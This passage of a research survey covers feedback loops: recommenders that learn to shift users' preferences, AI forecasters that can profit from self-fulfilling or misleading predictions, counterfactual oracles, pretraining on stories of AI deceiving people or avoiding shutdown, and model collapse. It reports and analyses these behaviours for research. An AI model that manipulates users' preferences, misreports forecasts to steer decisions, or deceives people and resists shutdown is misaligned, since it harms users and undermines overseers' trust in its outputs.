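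Clicks and replies can also be poor evidence of what people like. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reports on a study of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. The study found that the feed promotes posts that provoke anger and that replies do the most to raise the visibility of these posts. An angry reply may therefore cause the system to show the post to more people.

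### Incentives that a training method can reveal

Early research on this loop relied on simulations. Allison Chaney and colleagues (2018) simulated systems that train on clicks on their own earlier recommendations, and found that users' behaviour can become more alike. Ray Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied "degenerate" feedback, in which recommendations and users' interests reinforce each other until the interests become extreme.

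In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined whether a learning algorithm will exploit people's reactions even if its designers did not intend it to. An algorithm has an incentive to change its own inputs whenever doing so would improve its score. They call the incentive "hidden" if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would. For example, a news site could predict clicks more accurately if its least predictable readers left. Training a system only on the next click does not link today's recommendations to next month's readers, so this incentive stays hidden.

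One test of this used a simple prediction problem. A learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 but removes the 1 that came from the first, leaving about 1.25. Ordinary training almost never found this strategy, because each update is based only on the error in the current round.

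Krueger and his co-authors then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that had happened to predict above 0.5 had lower errors when the method compared them, so it copied them. With large populations, the learners often ended up using the unintended strategy, even though the loss was the same.

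A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the learners to ignore future rewards, so they should have defected. But Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without population-based training. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly gets a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting. It therefore credits the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

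Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. If a learner makes the next round easier, a different learner benefits. In both tests, this brought the unintended behaviour close to the level seen with ordinary training, but it did not work well on a simulated news site.

In that simulation, reading about a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. Population-based training made the system more accurate sooner but also made interests drift faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%; at low accuracy, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. Because the researchers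 built the users' reactions into the simulation, it can show that a training method makes drift worse but not that real readers drift.

### Estimating the shift before deployment

Context swapping is meant to keep the incentive hidden. Carroll and colleagues instead propose that a site estimate how a new system would change its users and penalize the system for changes the site has no reason to trust. They were concerned about the growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a long period. If some tastes lead to more clicks, for example because the site has more content to suit them, such a system can increase its reward by moving users toward those tastes.

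The site records menus and clicks but can't observe preferences directly. The method estimates them as follows:

1. A neural network takes in a user's past menus and clicks and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next. The choice formula above turns these into predicted clicks, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real clicks.
2. To test a new policy, meaning a rule for choosing menus, the site uses the network to estimate a user's next preferences. It generates a menu with the new policy and draws a simulated click.
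3. It adds the menu and the click to the user's history and repeats the process. Many such runs show where the policy would tend to move users.

Earlier simulations specified by hand how tastes change, but here the network learns this from data. The researchers still have to assume a formula for how users choose. The predictions are more likely to hold for a new policy if the past data come from many different policies.

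The site then has to decide which changes are acceptable. Instead of defining bad shifts, Carroll's team list a few "safe" ones and treat large departures from them as suspect. One safe option is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur if the site recommended items at random, which they call the "natural preference shift" and use as an approximation to having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is:

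D = sum over rounds of the average of (x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe)

Here x_t is the item the user chose in round t, u_t is the user's actual preferences, and u_t^safe is what they would be after the safe shift. For example, let preferences and items be directions on a circle, with an item's value equal to the cosine of the angle between them. If a policy moves a user from 130° to 80° and then shows items at 80°, each item's value to the user is 1. It would have been cos 50°, or about 0.64, with the original preferences, so the distance grows by about 0.36 per round. If the policy instead moved the user to 270° and showed items there, the distance would grow by about 1.77 per round, because the user would have disliked those items with the original preferences.

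The penalized objective sums the value of the chosen items under the user's actual preferences, initial preferences and preferences after a natural shift. A policy can still change the user's preferences, but it scores best with items the user would have liked without its influence.

The researchers trained the network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten rounds each and used another 2,500 to check its predictions. Simulated users adjusted their tastes toward what they expected the site to offer. Users with certain tastes also chose more consistently, so the system could benefit from moving others toward those tastes. The table gives the value of the chosen items over a whole history when the policies could train directly on the simulated users. The short-sighted policies accounted for only the current round.

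| Policy | Value under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but with items the same users would not have valued at the start. The short-sighted policy also shifted users' preferences toward such items, though less. The penalty cut engagement under reinforcement learning from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%, which would be expensive for a firm that earns money from engagement.

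A real site would have to train and evaluate its policies with the learned network. When the policies were trained this way, the penalized one had a true total of 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The network estimated these totals as 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the policies correctly but overestimated the harmful, unpenalized policy's total by a factor of about two.

The choice of a random feed as the reference is also debatable. Users who saw random items did not keep their initial preferences, and the tastes they developed were not necessarily better for them. The penalty would also count against a system that taught someone to enjoy opera if they would not have liked it initially or after using a random feed. The team accept this drawback and describe their approach as conservative. They also acknowledge that they chose a simulation in which the incentive to shift users' preferences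 would lead a reinforcement learning system to do so, which may not be true of every real site.

### Whose preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system should aim for if people's preferences can change. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging better habits. Alice would end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

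In the researchers' model, a person's current state determines how they judge each action. That state includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. The researchers call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every state the person could reach.

In another example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first one −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one 100. Showing him nothing scores 0. If a system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing conspiracy theories equals showing nothing after two rounds and scores higher after that, reaching −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 after ten. Reinforcement learning in recommender systems works roughly this way, because each click counts according to the user's preferences at that moment.

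More generally, suppose changing someone lowers a system's score by C points once, then raises it by ε points per round compared with the best alternative. The system makes up the loss after C/ε rounds, so one that plans far enough ahead will make the change even if ε is tiny.

Planning over a shorter period does not solve the problem. A clickbait headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the site less, and a system that looks only one step ahead ignores that lost trust. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait. A longer period can make a system account for the harm from some kinds of influence while increasing its reward for others.

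Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Who judges the system's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing the person can pay off, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so even more influence pays off |
| The person at the start | The system may resist later changes of mind |
| The person as they would have been without the system | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still influence them |
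| The person at each moment, but only if the system leaves their development unchanged | It often permits nothing but inaction |
| The person now, for the next step only | It allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and influence can still pay off |
| Every version, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | It often permits nothing but inaction |

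A system judged by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. The researchers adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

The final objective in the table is the most cautious. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and the system then looks for the best of those policies. A language course might qualify if the student would value it both before and after taking it. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies, because his original self objects to any conspiracy theory.

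The ratings alone don't determine what the system should do. If Bob were instead a student who dislikes classical music at first and later loves it, the ratings could be the same, but many people would approve of the influence. The penalized objective from 2022 has the same difficulty, because someone has to choose the weights for the three judgements it adds up from the table: those the person makes at each moment, made at the start, and would have made without the system. The 2024 paper concludes that there may be no definitive best policy when preferences change, but points out that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

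### Experiments on people

Both papers by Carroll's teams concern incentives, and neither measures whether real feeds change the people who use them. Several experiments since 2023 have tested this, mostly by measuring political attitudes rather than tastes in content.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like site with videos and recommendations taken from YouTube. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage for 15 to 30 minutes. In three of the experiments, participants chose up to five videos. After each video, some participants received four recommendations, three of them from the same political side as that video, while others received two from each side. The recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed,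 but had no substantial effect on their attitudes. In the fourth experiment, some people watched increasingly extreme videos, which had no substantial effect on their attitudes either.

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, and surveyed them between two weeks and three months later. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

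In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

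Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching on the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 41% of those who switched had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching had no significant effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

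Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on attitudes. This group was about three times as large as the group whose algorithm was switched on, so a small sample does not explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following these accounts after it was switched off. The chronological feed then showed them the activists' posts, so part of the algorithm's effect on what people saw persisted. The people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have differed from the others in how easily their views changed.

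Other experiments on the same platform have found that the feed affects how people feel about their political opponents. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* describes a 2025 experiment that reduced people's exposure to posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Their feelings toward political opponents shifted by more than two points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compared to about three years of ordinary change. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, users felt worse about the other side after reading tweets from the engagement-based feed than after reading tweets from the chronological one. Users reported these feelings after individual tweets, so the results do not show how long the feelings lasted.

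Together, these results count against the idea that a ranked feed quickly radicalizes most of its users, but the X experiment shows that a feed can change some opinions within weeks. None of the experiments tests the whole loop. Engagement and conservative opinions both rose on X, but this doesn't show that the change in opinion caused the extra engagement, or that the system had learned to produce it. To test that, researchers could show all participants the same random selection of posts after the experiment and see whether those who had used the algorithmic feed preferred the kinds of posts it had shown them.

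The experiments also provide little evidence about slow changes. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on needed to have an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. If a feed moved opinions steadily by 0.2 standard deviations a year, the effect after seven weeks would be only 0.027, and detecting it would take about 25,000 participants instead of the 1,206 in that comparison. But effects may not build up over time. Among people who had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and stayed on it, 41% had an unfavourable view of Zelensky, the same share as among those who switched to it for the experiment. The effect may therefore level off quickly, although the two groups had originally chosen different feeds.

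The algorithm's effect on the whole population could be larger or smaller than the difference between two groups of users. People who want an audience write posts that suit the algorithm, and users with a chronological feed see those posts too. Comparing the two groups leaves out this influence, as in the Italian traffic simulations. Measuring it would require changing the feed for whole communities, long enough for people to start writing different posts.

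## Predictors that choose among self-fulfilling forecasts (2023 to 2026)

The pollster in the bandwagon election had three forecasts that would each come true if published, and chose the winner by picking one. An AI system trained to forecast accurately could face the same kind of choice, and its training may lead it to pick a forecast for reasons unrelated to which outcome people want.

Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. If it publishes 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it publishes 99%, they panic and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second scores higher. An accurate forecast *p* has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second. The quadratic score, a standard reward for forecasters, is 1 minus twice this error, or 0.82 for the first and 0.98 for the second.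 The logarithmic score, the usual basis for training language models, is also higher for 99%, so an AI that maximizes either score will choose 99% over 10%.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, defend the common suspicion of self-fulfilling predictions, though they acknowledge that true predictions are hard to fault. They also argue that automation makes the problem worse.

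### Withholding some of the answers

AI safety researchers met this problem in designs for an "oracle", a powerful AI that can only answer questions. An oracle might be safer than an AI that acts, but its answers still affect the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. Users ask about something that an automatic system can check later, such as a company's profit.
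2. With a small probability, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The predictor can't raise its reward by influencing readers, so its best answer is the outcome it would expect if nobody read the prediction. Grunberg and Modigliani would have called this a private prediction.

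Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. For a company with an original profit of 6, the network would learn to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would come true, but the training doesn't reward it.

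This is a drawback for an investor but can be an advantage when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its answers to turn out false, because they hope to prevent what it describes.

The design also has practical drawbacks. To check a forecast of whether a treatment works, a hospital has to test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the forecast. The oracle learns only from erased cases, so with one erasure in 100, it would learn from only 100 of 10,000 questions. After an erasure, users can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The method also assumes that the oracle gives no weight to anything after the current question. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* confines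 erasures to the modeled world that the system uses for planning. Users then lose no answers, but the forecasts depend on how well the system can model a world in which users don't get the answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This wouldn't help the bank if both 10% and 99% were on the list. They advise against asking such an oracle any question where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

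Abram Demski presented the problem in a 2019 fictional story about a forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, the machine's apparent purpose is to be accurate, but it ends up interfering with the world, partly by making events more predictable. The same article collects cases involving human forecasters. For example, some traders on the political betting site PredictIt created fake polls to fool other forecasters and the media. This shows what people will do when they have a stake in forecasts, but not what an AI would learn to do. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that an AI might not need a detailed model of itself to make self-fulfilling forecasts, because believing in extremely accurate predictors could be enough.

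### What scoring rules reward

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a lower expected score. The quadratic and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. This guarantee assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper.

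Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped the assumption that forecasts don't affect outcomes. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it is public. Such a forecast is a fixed point. A 1954 theorem guarantees that one exists if the response to the forecast is continuous, but the highest-scoring forecast may not be a fixed point.

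With two outcomes and the quadratic score, a short calculation shows why. If publishing *p* makes the event happen with probability *f*(*p*), the expected squared error is:

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = p² + f(p)(1 − 2p)

When the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 100%, the slope of this expression is zero there, which gives:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

The left side is the forecast's inaccuracy, and f′(p) is the slope of the response. The best forecast is therefore accurate only if it is 50% or if small changes to it have no effect. In the coin example, the slope was 0.2 and the bank's best forecast for borrowers with strong files was 83.3%, which was too high by 0.2 × 33.3, or about 6.7 points.

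Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general bound on the inaccuracy:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f × L_G / γ

Here L_f is the steepest slope of the response. G(p) is the expected score of a forecast *p* that comes true, L_G is the steepest slope of G, and γ is its smallest curvature, which must be positive. The response and the score must also be differentiable. For two outcomes and the quadratic score, the bound on the forecast probability's error is half of L_f, so a slope of at most 0.2 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. If L_f is less than 1, there is only one fixed point, and the optimal forecast's distance from it is at most the bound divided by 1 − L_f, which is 12.5 points here. At slopes of 1 or more, the optimal forecast can be much further from a fixed point.

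Their own bank-run example has a steeper response. The chance of a run is:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasting a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run makes that the actual chance. Under the quadratic score, the 10% and 90% forecasts score equally, each with an expected squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 100% scores best, with an expected squared error of only 0.054, even though it is inaccurate and makes the chance of a run 94.6%.

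Changing the scoring rule does not solve this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper rule, some response makes an inaccurate forecast score higher than the only accurate one. If the response is a smooth function drawn at random from a wide enough range, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 100%. They also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. On average, the highest-scoring forecast was a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it caused and 0.15 from the fixed point. These responses were arbitrary, so the averages don't indicate how large the errors would be in practice.

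With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the slope can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small by using a score that grows exponentially. If the slope is at most 1 and the designer wants errors below about 0.7 points, the score must weight accuracy near 67% about 130,000 times as heavily as accuracy near 50%. An AI trained on such a score might learn very little about events with a chance near 50%. Every rule that achieves a small error has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

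The exponential score does not remove the preference among true forecasts either. Because G is convex, with two outcomes it is always largest at either the lowest or the highest true forecast. A designer who already knew that 10% was better for the depositors could choose a rule that favours it, but no proper rule would favour 60%, which lies between the lowest and the highest.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a two-outcome model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. This result is theoretical, and an auditor of a real forecast would have to estimate what would have happened without the forecast.

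A predictor that gives a separate forecast for each possible decision can also manipulate which decision is made. Suppose a hospital asks an AI how likely each of two treatments is to succeed, then gives patients the one with the higher forecast. The treatments actually succeed 50% and 10% of the time. If the AI forecasts honestly, the hospital chooses the first treatment and the AI's average squared error is 0.25. If the AI instead forecasts 5% for the first treatment and 10% for the second, the hospital chooses the second and the error falls to 0.09. Nobody tries the first treatment, so nobody discovers that its forecast was false. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a proposal by Yiling Chen and others to randomize some decisions, which would expose such forecasts but would also give some patients the worse treatment.

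### Competition, and training that ignores influence

A forecaster who is one of many has less to gain by exaggerating. Suppose a newspaper publishes the average of 100 forecasts and scores each forecaster separately. If the response to the average has a slope of 0.2, its slope with respect to any one forecast is 0.002, and the best forecast is off by at most 0.1 points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast. If each trader has little weight, the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point.

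The market could still settle on the fixed point where the bank fails. The result also depends on traders acting separately. A hundred copies of the same AI might all exaggerate in the same way if their training rewarded their joint accuracy, and together they would then have the influence of one large trader. Traders can also affect events outside the market, as the makers of fake polls tried to do.

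Training can instead ignore the forecast's effect on the outcome, as repeated retraining does. Programmers call this a "stop-gradient" because the calculation of how to improve the score stops before it reaches the outcome. Like repeated retraining, this method can settle on a fixed point if the outcome responds weakly enough to the forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI trained like this could be safer, because its forecasts would be honest and its training wouldn't reward one fixed point over another. But in their bank-run example, repeated retraining moves the forecast toward 10% if it starts below 60% and toward 90% if it starts above 60%, so an arbitrary starting value could determine whether the bank survives.

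Other parts of training can also reintroduce the incentive to influence outcomes. Some forms of reinforcement learning try different forecasts and keep those that score best, which leads back to the performative optimum. A developer who trains many models and keeps the most accurate may accidentally do the same, much as population-based training revealed a hidden incentive in simulated recommenders. Even if training rewards only honest forecasts, the model may learn a different aim that gives the same answers in training but not in new situations.

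### Text that predicts AI misbehaviour

Forecasts about AI can influence AI systems by entering their training data. A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the internet, and then post-trained to behave as an assistant. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher writing as TurnTrout (2025), warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that pretraining on predictions that AI will have bad goals could make a model more likely to adopt them. A model told to act as an AI assistant may rely on what it has read about how AI systems act. Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

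In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) each. One model used ordinary web data. For a second, they replaced the documents that a list of blocked terms had flagged as being about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, and well in the other's.

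The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalize. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training data | Questions used for documents | Held-out questions |
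|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence is much stronger for good examples than for bad ones. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by six points on the questions they came from and had no effect on the others. Filtering lowered the rate on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary text about AI does some harm. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals, so the result can't show that predictions of misbehaviour were responsible.

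All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained on extra misaligned documents also did better than the one trained on ordinary data, the opposite of what Turner's argument implies. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, they found increases in misalignment that lasted through post-training.

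The timing of the aligned documents also mattered less than expected. When they were added only in the last 1% of training, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. A developer could therefore train an existing model on them instead of starting again. The models with extra aligned documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

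The models are small by current standards. The researchers trained only one of each kind, so some differences could be due to chance. Choosing between two described actions is also very different from acting. A model could learn that AI systems in such stories choose the scrupulous option, yet not act that way itself during a long task. The post-training was simpler than what leading AI companies use, and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI. More relevant post-training might have reduced the differences between the models. The aligned documents also did not prevent "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of unsafe data makes it behave badly more generally.

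If the effect occurs in larger models, writers might not have to stop warning about AI. Adding examples of good behaviour worked better than removing text about AI, and many of those examples described an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it. Warnings also reach developers, who may respond by making their systems safer, so a prediction of misbehaviour could be self-defeating as well as self-fulfilling. The experiment measured only the effect of predictions in the training data.

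## Generative models trained on model-made data (2023 to 2026)

Generative models produce text or images that resemble their training data. People publish many of these outputs online, where developers may collect them to train later models. A later model can then learn to repeat an earlier model's mistakes and omissions, even if none of the text is about AI.

Model collapse is a loss of diversity or accuracy in generative models trained over generations on model-made data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought it to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its outputs hardly resemble the original data and often vary much less.

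### How variety disappears

Suppose a simple model describes people's heights with a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution defined by a mean and a variance. Its developer fits the model to 100 real heights, draws 100 new heights from it, fits the next model to those, and so on. Each fit uses maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The heights in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so this method underestimates the variance by 1% on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37% of the original. A few runs with a large variance raise this average, so a typical run ends lower, at about 13%.

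Rare cases disappear first. In the original distribution, about one person in 370 has a height more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, the model produces a height that far from the mean about once in 1.4 million draws. Similarly, a word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words, compared with 0.6% for a word that makes up 5%. A model fitted only to a sample that lacks a word will never produce that word.

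Larger samples slow model collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) reports that the time until a model stops producing a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. For a Gaussian refitted to *n* samples in each generation, the standard deviation approaches zero after roughly *n* generations.

With unlimited samples, refitting would return the same Gaussian every time, so every model would be a stable point. With finite samples, sampling error moves the model away from the real distribution. The model's own outputs don't correct this drift, but real data can. If ten of the 100 heights in each generation came from real people, the expected variance would settle at about 95% of the original.

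Shumailov and colleagues identify two sources of collapse besides sampling error. The first is the limits of the model class. A single Gaussian can't reproduce a distribution with two peaks, however much data it has. On its own, this error occurs only in the first generation, because a Gaussian can fit another Gaussian's outputs perfectly. The second is training error, which comes from the learning procedure, for example from a bias in the optimization method.

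### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, and used these predictions to train the next generation of the model.

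Fine-tuning a language model on real articles reduced its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model predicts each token about as well as if it were choosing at random among 34 equally likely ones. Later generations, trained on model-made text, did worse, but the decline was minor when each generation's training included a random 10% of the original data.

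For models trained without any original data, the article gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or an increase of 20 to 28 points. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined a 2023 version of the experiment and found that perplexity rose, then fell to a plateau 12.5 to 50% above the first model's. A rise from 20 to 28 is 40%, which would fit this range.

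Later models produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that the original would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The experiment shows that training on model-made text can damage a small model within a few generations, but its design affects how far the result applies. Beam search, the method used to generate the text, looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out some of the variety a model could produce. However, every prompt came from a real article, which kept the outputs closer to the original data than a fully closed loop would.

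### Replacing old data or adding to them

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most earlier experiments had discarded the old data in each generation. They compared this with keeping all earlier data, including the original real data, and adding each generation's outputs to it.

They proved how much this matters for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. Let *d* be the number of features, *T* the number of cases added in each generation, and σ² the variance of the noise in the outcomes. If new data replace the old, the expected error of the *n*th model is:

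σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If the data accumulate, it is:

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. With ten features, 111 cases per generation and a noise variance of 1, the first factor is 0.1, which gives these errors:

| Generation | Replacing data | Accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.163 |

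The error stays bounded because each new batch is a smaller share of the data than the last. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data, so its noise shifts the fitted weights a tenth as much, and the squared error from that noise is a hundredth as large. By generation 100, only 1% of the data is real, but the error has almost stopped growing.

Having more data explains only part of this benefit. If the developer instead trained each model on an equally large dataset drawn entirely from the previous model, the error would grow with the logarithm of *n*. It would reach about 0.52 after 100 generations and keep rising without limit.

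Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At every model size they tried, replacing the original stories with model output raised the error on those stories, while adding model output to them kept the error level or lowered it. Because models wrote the original stories, the experiment tests whether later models stay close to their original data but not whether they preserve the variety of human writing.

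When data accumulated, a model of molecular structures kept a roughly constant error over eight generations. For a model of human faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses. The regression bound therefore doesn't guarantee that every generative model will keep its rare cases.

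### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In some, collapse is a rise in error, which can mean any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. In others, it is a loss of variety, such as the disappearance of rare cases or whole categories, or the appearance of outputs unlike any real data. In another, it is a decline in how much additional data improve a model.

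Researchers can therefore disagree about the same result. In a 2023 study, the error of a face generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the study, called this a collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing. The regression example also allows both readings, since accumulation limits the growth in error but still leaves it up to 64% higher than the first model's.

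This also helps explain conflicting claims about how much synthetic data is safe. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argue that performance suffers unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks toward zero. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as highly sensitive to even minimal amounts of synthetic data. By contrast, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites error bounds that require only a non-negligible share of real data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that such requirements can be sufficient but not necessary, because the error can stay bounded even as the real share tends to zero, as long as data accumulate.

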